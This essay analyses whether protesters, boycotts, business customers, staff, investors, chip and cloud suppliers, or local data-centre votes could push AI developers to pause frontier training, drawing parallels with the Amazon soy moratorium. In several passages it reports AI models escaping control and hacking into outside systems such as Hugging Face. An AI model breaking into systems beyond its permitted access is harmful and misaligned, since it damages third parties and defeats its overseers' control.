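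On 29 September, at a White House meeting, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check whether they worked, and have a committee of its board review the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised to.

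Trump gathered most of the leading American developers and the company that designs many of their chips to sign the accord, but they did not agree to slow down. Earlier that day Trump had said he would "never stifle" the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

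The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it, but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The soy pact had no legal force either, but a farmer who broke its terms lost most of his buyers. Nobody has promised to stop buying from an AI developer or selling it chips if it fails an audit under the accord.

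In a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI listed "pacing the frontier" among its aims and promised concrete proposals on it "soon". The proposals in that paper were about cybersecurity.

### What the protesters wanted

Protest groups had been asking for much more. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop training of the most powerful general AI systems until someone can show they are safe. It lobbies politicians and holds lawful demonstrations. In June 2025 its supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused Google of breaking a promise about safety testing when it released a new model. Sixty British politicians later signed a letter making the same complaint. Google said it had kept its promise.

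Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants governments to permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025, co-founder Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Another hunger striker, Michaël Trazzi, made a more modest request in London. He asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other developers did the same. Neither striker got the commitment he wanted.

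The protests continued in 2026. In February, a few hundred people marched past AI companies' London offices. In March, Trazzi led a march in San Francisco to ask the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for a similar conditional promise. Meanwhile, the QuitGPT boycott urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

Like the soy traders' joint signing, Trazzi's demand addresses the problem of going first. A company that accepted it would lose nothing unless its rivals stopped too. Hassabis moved towards this in September when he endorsed pacing, but he did not promise to stop anything, even conditionally.

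It is hard to find a step in 2026 that the protesters clearly caused. OpenAI's August statement and Fortune's reports on both companies' August stops mention the break-ins, company policy and the staff letter, but no protest. Companies would rather not admit to giving in to people who block their doors, so this omission is only weak evidence that the protests had no effect. But in the soy case, McDonald's gave way within hours of a protest at its restaurants, and no AI developer has done anything like that.

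### What moved the companies

Accidents are the best explanation for the training stops. Three of the four followed incidents in which a company's own models had got out of control. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its written statement it listed the break-in first among its reasons and said it had shut down some research work immediately afterwards. Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

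OpenAI's own safety policy, the 2023 Preparedness Framework, also played a part. It committed the company to holding back development of a model whose hacking abilities reached a "critical" level. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it slowed work on the model and told the White House, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to make promises in advance. But OpenAI was already rewriting the policy when it announced the slowdown, and it did not need any other company's consent to do so.

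It is unclear how much staff pressure contributed to the August stops. Some people in the industry, including a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, saw them as a direct result of the letter. The timing makes this doubtful for OpenAI, because Altman seems to have described the stop at about the time the letter came out. Staff may have had more influence by leaving. Several of OpenAI's senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. But Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Staff pressure alone got Google out of one military contract, but on training, managers seem to have listened mainly after an accident had proved the staff right.

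Fear of regulation probably explains more of what happened in September. Amodei published his essay less than two months before the midterm elections. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire public warning, and members of Congress were urging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a law to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid strict regulation written by others. The White House Accord fits this explanation even better, since the companies got a friendly government's approval for controls that some of them already had.

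Some of these people were plainly worried, and the politics gave them a reason to say so at the same time. Days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that developers might need to slow down because AI was doing more of the research and becoming harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Altman also said that weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do.

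Campaigners helped with one of these steps, the staff letter. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Adler's group Guidelight, helped organise it and got chief scientists of rival companies to sign the same text. The protesters outside had never managed that, but the letter asked for much less than they did.

A campaign for a pause could learn from comparing the soy case with the events of 2026. In the soy case, Greenpeace created the scandal and then held out for a fixed line. In 2026 the AI companies' own models caused the scandal, with no campaigner involved. The companies were frightened and under attack, and their leaders took up a demand for "pacing", which each company could define for itself.

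## Do AI companies have customers who would press them to pause?

No large customer appears to have asked an AI developer to stop or slow training. Many consumers boycotted OpenAI in early 2026 over a military contract, and OpenAI changed the contract within days. But the boycott was not about training, and many who left ChatGPT moved to Claude, which is made by Anthropic, another frontier developer. Businesses now provide about half of OpenAI's revenue and most of Anthropic's, and so far they have mostly chosen whichever developer had the better model.

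### Why brand campaigns work

David Baron, an economist at Stanford, used the term "private politics" for conflicts that campaigners and companies fight out between themselves, without a new law or a court case. In a model that he and Daniel Diermeier published in 2007, a campaign consists of a demand, a threat of harm if the company refuses, and a promised reward if it agrees. The reward may be public praise, or just that the campaigners go away. Put very simply, the company gives in if

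cost of meeting the demand < expected damage from the campaign + value of the reward

Campaigners with little money should therefore look for a company that would lose little by giving in but a lot from a campaign, which is often not the company doing the damage. McDonald's fitted this description but Cargill did not, which helps explain why Cargill held out longer. Each company that gave in increased what the next one stood to lose by refusing.

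By this reasoning, a famous bank, shop or airline that uses an AI model is a better target than a frontier developer, which would have to give up its next product. The customer could change supplier or stay with an older model, and most of the people it serves would never notice. Nobody seems to have targeted such a company in a campaign for a pause, so we don't know how quickly one would give in. We also don't know whether pressure from these customers would matter to the developer, which depends on who provides its income.

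### Who pays for AI

At the start of 2026, OpenAI got 60 percent of its revenue from consumers and 40 percent from businesses. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue months earlier than planned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. In November she said the split was even, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Over the third quarter, business revenue had doubled and consumer revenue had grown by 20 percent. Those growth rates imply that businesses had provided only about 38 percent of revenue in the previous quarter.

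Consumers still matter a lot to OpenAI. It has more than 100 million subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users, and consumers provided half of its revenue in a $10 billion quarter, which is a lot of money to put at risk. But their share of revenue is shrinking fast.

Anthropic depends much less on consumers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. About 40 million smaller customers, some of them presumably small businesses, provided the rest. On average, each large customer paid about $2.2 million and each small one about $230, so Anthropic would lose as much revenue if one average large customer left as if more than 9,000 small ones did. An earlier estimate by PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put businesses' share of revenue at 80 percent.

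Google doesn't publish a comparable split for its AI models. It sells them to businesses through its cloud division and to individuals by subscription, but most of its income comes from advertising. Google would lose very little money if people cancelled their Gemini subscriptions but kept using its search engine.

### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT began before the military contract. Its organisers first objected to political donations by OpenAI's leaders and to the company's government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a group that supports President Trump. According to Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider boycott of technology companies, QuitGPT's organisers believed that the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy. Leaving ChatGPT took a few seconds, and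 other chatbots were about as good.

The boycott began growing quickly at the end of February. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government cut the company off. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the military's classified networks. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting the public at risk for profit.

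The campaign soon said that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. According to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, this total included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or signed up on the website. By 9 March, *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* (Bhargava, 2026) was describing 2.5 million people who had "chosen to delete ChatGPT". That number probably came from the campaign's counter, so many of those people may not have deleted ChatGPT.

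The best measurements come from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

| Measure, United States | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, Saturday 28 February | Up 295% on the day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average for 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% on the previous 30 days |
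| ChatGPT's daily users, 28 February | Down 13% on the day before |
| ChatGPT's daily users, 1 March | Down 5% on the day before, and 2% on the previous week |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | Up 51% on the day before |

Uninstalls nearly quadrupled in a day, but Lee doesn't give the starting number. The fall in daily users also overstates the change, since 28 February was a Saturday and people probably use ChatGPT less when they are not at work. The week-on-week fall of 2 percent is likely a better guide. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3 percent that Monday.

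Even a much bigger walkout would have cost OpenAI little, because most people use ChatGPT for free. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* considers a scenario in which 10 million people leave. If 5 percent of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or roughly a third of one percent of its revenue target for the year. The most generous assumption is that all of Bhargava's 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and never came back. In that case, OpenAI would lose $600 million a year, or 2 percent of the target.

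OpenAI's later results show no obvious damage. Its annualized revenue rose from $25 billion at the end of February to $40 billion in August. Third-quarter revenue grew by nearly 50 percent, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed to new models, price cuts and AI agents that automate work. The boycott may still have slowed growth in the spring. Brockman later called the first half of the year difficult, but 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, linked this to OpenAI lagging behind Anthropic among business customers. ChatGPT had also been losing market share to Google and other rivals before the Pentagon deal, as Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*.

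### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded to the backlash on Monday 2 March, three days after the deal, by publishing new contract language. The same day, Sam Altman said the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*.

The first version, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the military use the models for all lawful purposes and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new text made two changes:

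- The military may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and this includes tracking them with personal data bought from companies.
- The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, cannot use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI kept the contract, and the new language did not change the clause on autonomous weapons. Critics questioned how much the surveillance terms would prevent, since the terms cover only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. No one had formally signed the terms when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change.

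It is hard to say how much of this the boycott won, because OpenAI was also facing bad press and worried staff. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it "cared about placating employees". He was a rival writing during a quarrel, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it was out of date. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that the street protest drew only about three dozen people and took place the day after OpenAI announced the first changes, so it can't have caused them.

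Baron's reasoning fits what happened quite well. A few extra sentences in a contract cost OpenAI very little and might calm both users and employees. Giving up the contract would have cost more, and OpenAI kept it. A pause would cost even more, and the boycott's direct cost to OpenAI was probably far too small to make one worthwhile.

The protesters also did not share one demand that OpenAI could meet, whereas Greenpeace could tell McDonald's exactly what to stop buying. Those who spoke to Platformer were worried about surveillance, killer robots, data centres' use of water and electricity, billionaires and human extinction. David Krueger, a computer scientist who was there, hoped to build a "broad anti-AI coalition", which may attract more people.

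### Where the users went

QuitGPT recommended Claude, Google's Gemini and some smaller privacy-focused and open-source chatbots. On 2 March, for the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT. Several people at the protest told Platformer that they had never needed to quit ChatGPT because they already used Claude.

This was a sensible result for a campaign about military contracts, because people punished the company that had signed and rewarded the one that had refused. A similar result would be nearly useless to a campaign about training, because Anthropic and Google also train frontier models and new subscribers help pay for the next ones. The amounts were small at first, since Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, but a larger boycott would help rivals more.

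In the soy campaign, McDonald's could ask for the same beans from old farmland, but a customer who wants a frontier model currently can't get one from a developer that isn't training a better one. If one developer paused and the others continued, boycotting the others would make sense because it would reward the company that had paused. A boycott might therefore be more useful for protecting a pause than for starting one.

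Another answer is to boycott the whole industry. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, proposed this in September in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust to follow instructions, and would end the boycott once they had fixed this. He doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but thinks unreliable systems with internet access could cause a catastrophe.

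His proposal removes the reward for rivals, but it is harder to follow than QuitGPT because people would have to do without a tool that many of them use every day. The proposal doesn't seem to have caught on so far. OpenAI reported more than one billion weekly users in August (OpenAI, 2026) and had 1.2 billion by November.

### What business customers ask for

Business customers do set conditions, and some restrict what they use. According to a headline in The Information, which ran alongside Weinberg's *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen have limited their use of Anthropic's products over fears about data. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that such worries can affect sales. Its revenue grew by 45 percent in three months, slow by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, Mowshowitz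 (2026) blames this on its terms for retaining customers' data and on some models that people disliked, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

These conditions concern the product the customer is buying. There seems to be no public case of a company making a purchase depend on how fast its supplier trains new models. The most forceful demand from any customer in 2026 came from the Pentagon, which wanted fewer restrictions. The Pentagon gave its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's AI, and Lockheed Martin said it would comply. The decision spread down the supply chain much as McDonald's decision had.

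Businesses want better models because a more capable one can take over more work. According to Sacra, customers that were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Many also fear falling behind. In an August report on business use of ChatGPT, OpenAI described a "frontier gap" between companies that use AI heavily and those that don't. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that a table in the same report shows no statistically significant link between AI use and revenue per employee. This suggests that some customers could wait for the next model without losing as much as they think, although AI's gains may take time or show up elsewhere.

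Businesses might also welcome a slower pace. A bank does not want an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, and it might prefer fewer releases with more testing. Anthropic evidently sees a commercial danger in such behavior. It warned investors in its IPO filing that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

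The third quarter was a fair test of customer pressure, and the results were mixed. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and it twice stopped some of its training, yet its business revenue doubled. This suggests that businesses weren't shunning developers whose models had run out of control, although Anthropic had disclosed break-ins too, so it may not have looked like a safer alternative. On the other hand, the training stops don't seem to have driven customers away. Businesses were buying models that already existed, and a few weeks' delay to the next one probably mattered little to them. A long pause while a rival sold a better model would be a much harder test of whether customers would stay.

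A cautious buyer also has easier options than asking for a pause, such as staying on an older model, limiting what its agents may do, or waiting a few months before adopting a new release. These protect the buyer but let the developer keep training. Most of the danger that campaigners worry about would fall on people other than the buyer, just as the loss of the Amazon fell on people other than McDonald's customers. Campaigners would therefore have to make it embarrassing for a business to buy from a developer that would not pause.

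If they managed that, the numbers would be less hopeless than for consumers. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A buyers' group like the one McDonald's led could promise to stay with a developer that paused and threaten to leave those that didn't. But the biggest buyers may be the least willing to join, because they are probably mostly software companies that build Claude into their own products and compete with each other partly on how good the model is.

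### Staff and investors

Employees are the best substitute for a famous customer. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and losing them would hurt a company immediately. Employees also know more than any outsider about what happens in training. QuitGPT's protesters seem to have understood this, since they chanted "Quit your job!" outside OpenAI's office.

So far, though, few researchers with strong fears have made that threat. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, and that nobody yet had a plan for making a superintelligence safe. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. People who think this way may stay because they expect a less careful company to take the lead if theirs falls behind. Many also own shares in their employer, which could lose value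 in a pause. Even the staff who signed the July letter did not use it to threaten to stop work.

Investors have shown even less interest in restraint. During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's investors reportedly expressed support for its executives but focused on avoiding a ban that would cost the company military contractors' business. Some complained that Amodei was antagonising officials. No major investor seems to have publicly made its money conditional on a pause. OpenAI was raising funds in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors at that price are presumably counting on much better models.

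Shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to pause. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose most of the board, and that the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. This would also make it hard for shareholders to stop the founders and the trust from pausing. Anthropic also has less need to please investors in the short run, because by Mowshowitz's count it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. But he reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own and will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does.

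## Could chip makers, cloud companies or data-centre sites enforce a pause?

Chip makers and cloud companies could probably stop most frontier training if they acted together, because there are few of them and developers depend on them. None seems to have offered to do so. Refusing developers would lose them sales, several own shares in the developers, and the head of Nvidia wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Governments have restricted the chip supply to hold back Chinese developers, but they did so by law. Towns can also refuse to host a data centre, as many did in November 2026, though the company can often build elsewhere.

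### Why soy traders could afford to refuse a farm

The traders in the soy pact bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy, so a farmer they turned away had few other buyers. The traders also had to be willing to turn farmers away, which was easier because they could replace the soy. If a trader had a hundred suppliers and one planted on newly cleared land, the trader could still fill a ship by buying a little more from the other ninety-nine, or from a neighbouring farmer who had ploughed up old pasture. Wilmar, with hundreds of palm oil mills to choose from, could replace a supplier in much the same way.

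The traders' business in the Amazon grew under the pact. The area planted with soy more than tripled, and Rausch and colleagues found that the participating companies increased their presence in the region. They also found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the pact and in nearby areas outside it. If the pact had made acceptable soy scarce, traders would probably have had to pay more for it.

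An AI supplier can also turn away one customer and serve another. But a pause campaign would want less frontier training overall, whereas the soy pact let farmers grow more soy. The campaign would gain nothing if Nvidia refused one developer and sold the same chips to another that was also training a frontier model.

### How few suppliers there are

Besides Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies, AI developers depend on less familiar suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns on silicon, and a few manufacturers make the very fast memory that AI chips need.

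| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML | The only commercial supplier of the most advanced printing machines |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | 72.5% of the contract manufacturing market, second quarter of 2026 |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly the whole market |
| Chip design | Nvidia; Google and Amazon, with their own designs | Nvidia sells most of the AI chips on the open market |
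| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure, second quarter of 2026 |

TSMC's record share comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its nearest rivals were Samsung with 5.9 percent and the Chinese company SMIC with 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include chips for phones, cars and many other products, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher. The cloud figure, from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), covers all kinds of rented computing, so it is only a rough guide to who controls AI training.

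The early stages of this chain are more concentrated than the soy trade, where several companies had to agree before they could shut a farmer out. The cloud stage is less concentrated, and some developers are becoming suppliers themselves. In the third quarter, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, entered the research firm Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Google can train its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so neither Nvidia nor another cloud company could stop it by refusing to supply it. Only companies further up the chain, such as TSMC, could stop it that way.

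A refusal to sell would take the longest to have an effect at the most concentrated stages of the supply chain. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, developers could keep training on those already installed. A cloud company could cut off a customer within days, as Amazon did in January 2021 to Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, after the attack on the US Capitol. But a frontier developer is one of the largest customers a cloud company can have, far larger than Parler was.

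Cloud companies also know more than chip makers about who is using the chips. TSMC doesn't know whether a chip it makes will be used to train a new model or run an old one, and Nvidia may sell that chip to a cloud company with thousands of customers. The cloud company knows who those customers are and how much computing they rent, although it may not know what their software is doing.

### What a supplier would lose

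How much a supplier loses by refusing a developer depends on who else wants the chips. When chips are scarce, the supplier can easily sell them to someone else. Suppliers could therefore help enforce a pact that most developers had already joined. If one developer broke it, a cloud company could rent that developer's chips to others that had kept to the pact and wanted to serve more customers with existing models. This is fairly close to what the soy traders did.

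Starting a pause this way would cost much more, because suppliers would have to refuse training orders from every developer at once. They could still sell computing for running existing models, but that might not fill their data centres. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, more than six times its annualized revenue in August 2026. It is presumably counting on selling much better models to pay for them.

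The type of limit would matter too. The investment commentator Michael Parekh discusses this in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a post about Dario Amodei's latest proposals. In September Amodei had suggested two ways to slow the frontier:

- limit the compute that developers use for research on new capabilities
- block models that reach certain abilities without safeguards to match

Parekh points out that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas limits on models' abilities would not. A cloud company can count the chips a customer is renting, but it can't easily judge how capable the customer's model is. It could therefore enforce a compute cap more easily than a limit on ability, but the cap would probably lose it more money.

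Several suppliers have also invested in the developers. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google has invested in it too. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. If one of these suppliers enforced a pause, it would lose the customer's payments, and its shares in that customer might also fall in value. Soy traders lent farmers money, but they mostly wanted repayment in beans and did not depend on how much more forest the farmer cleared.

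Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so they would be policing their competitors. If Google refused to rent chips to Anthropic but kept training its own Gemini models, Anthropic would have good reason to suspect Google's motives. A supplier pact would be more credible if the same limits applied to the suppliers' own models, but those companies would then give up their next products as well as some sales.

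Cloud companies are famous, which gives a campaign one way to pressure them. Amazon and Microsoft held back face recognition from the police in 2020 when public anger was high, and both sell many things besides computing for AI developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed Amodei's call for pacing in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. But Nadella could support a slower pace without losing a customer, and he does not appear to have offered to refuse compute to a developer that went too fast.

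### Nvidia's opposition

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, publicly disagreed with slowing down before Amodei's essay came out. Six days after the essay, he said in an interview that the industry should develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

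Huang had sounded less absolute a few weeks earlier, when he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). By September he put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero and said that the industry should go as fast as it could, whatever anyone else did. He also said the industry would never release products before they were ready, so he seems to accept that a company may delay its own product for safety. He would presumably be disappointed if a customer chose to slow down, but would not resist. This does not imply that he would accept a pact that required Nvidia to refuse willing customers.

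Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but he may well believe what he says. Either way, a campaign would find Nvidia harder to move than McDonald's, which had little reason to insist on soy from cleared forest. Nearly all of Nvidia's business depends on faster AI development. Few of its customers would stop buying out of disgust, since the biggest are the cloud companies and AI developers themselves.

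Nvidia has made concessions under political pressure. In December 2026 Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee to answer questions about Nvidia chips reaching China illegally. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said Nvidia had appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls, and developed technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. A supplier pact would need a similar way to track chips. But Huang also told the senators that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply, whereas a campaign for a voluntary pact would ask him to do much more than obey the law.

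### What governments have done with the chokepoint

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the long-term aim has been to limit the compute Chinese companies can get for frontier AI. At first the rules mainly covered shipments of goods, so a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips in another country.

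A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, described its purpose as stopping companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions. It works roughly like this:

1. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
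2. "Significant" means above 12 million units on the government's scale of total processing performance. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022.
3. Data centres that share work as one system count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.
4. Later changes of use count as well. An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a licence before using them to provide that much compute to a Chinese one.

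Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass the chips on to China. It mostly exempts American-owned users in those countries.

A voluntary pact could borrow much of this design. Cloud companies could agree to check who their largest customers are, add up the computing each one uses across linked sites, and refuse further computing to any developer that breaks a pause. The rule shows that regulators, at least, think such checks are practical.

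The history of the controls is less encouraging. Suppliers had few reasons to hold back until the law made them, and some chips got through even then. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to the committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A voluntary pact would carry no legal penalties, so more chips would probably get through. But its task would be easier in one respect, because it would mainly need to restrain a few well-known American developers, who could hardly hide a very large chip purchase behind small middlemen for long.

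The law also meant that no supplier had to go first, because a licence requirement applies to Nvidia and its American rivals alike. In a voluntary pact, each supplier would have to trust the others not to take the customers it turned away. The soy traders solved this by signing together through their trade associations. Chip and cloud companies could try the same, but they would be restricting sales to their best customers. They would also be departing from government policy, which has used the controls to keep American developers ahead of China, not to slow them down.

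*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed proposal for governments to enforce a halt by controlling chips. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and describes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level some models had already passed by 2025, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would track new chips as they left the factories, and police and intelligence agencies would look for existing ones. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

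The researchers think even this would not be enough, because developers could keep improving their models with better training methods on the same chips. They therefore also propose restricting some research. Chip and cloud companies have no obvious way to enforce such limits, so a supplier boycott might slow progress considerably without stopping it.

### Data-centre sites

A developer also needs somewhere to put the chips. Data centres for frontier training are huge, show up on satellite images and usually need permission from people who live nearby. Those people may have a vote, and campaigners can protest at the site, as Greenpeace did over soy at Cargill's port in Santarém.

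On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured restriction in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the measures, which had quite different effects.

| What the 40 results did | Number |
|---|---|
| Banned data centres completely | 5 |
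| Banned some, such as large ones | 12 |
| Halted development for six months | 3 |
| Added zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused rezoning or other steps towards construction | 6 |
| Expressed opposition without binding force | 9 |

Half of the results were therefore bans or temporary halts, and nearly a quarter had no legal force. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The largest AI campuses need a gigawatt or more, at least 40 times that limit, so these bans would keep them out. But Ohio already has more than 200 working data centres, and a vote against new construction doesn't close them.

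Nobody seems to have measured yet whether ballot votes against data centres slow frontier AI or mostly move construction elsewhere. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), said the results further complicated the industry's expansion plans. Parekh thinks the expansion will adjust but continue.

If some towns refuse data centres, construction will probably move elsewhere. A frontier developer needs only a few very large sites, so it can still build if hundreds of towns refuse and a few agree. It can also build abroad. The soy pact pushed forest clearing elsewhere, which offset about half of the forest saved. Moving a training run from Ohio to North Dakota could offset all of the benefit, because users won't know or care where the developer trained the model.

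Moving a planned data centre to another site takes time. A site needs land, cooling and above all a large supply of electricity, and a company that loses one after months of planning may have to join the queue for a grid connection somewhere else. If enough places refuse at once, the delays could add up. The effect would come late, though, because a data centre refused in 2026 might not have been ready to train models until 2028. Developers could keep using their existing sites in the meantime.

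A state's refusal to host new data centres would be harder for developers to avoid than a town's. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and candidates who promised tougher rules won governorships in Ohio, Georgia and Texas. If several states with plenty of electricity stopped construction together, developers might have to ration compute between training new models and serving customers. But this would be regulation rather than a voluntary pause.

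Most voters were not asking for a pause in AI, either. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the rejections to anger over utility costs and pollution. A campaign for a pause could still work with these voters, since blocking a site has the same effect whatever the reason. In Grove City, Ohio, developments that use more than 20 megawatts will now need voters' approval, which gives campaigners a chance to fight each project. But a developer could address the complaints by paying for its own power supply and using less water. It might then win the vote and train its next model on schedule.

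## Could outsiders tell whether a company was keeping to a pause?

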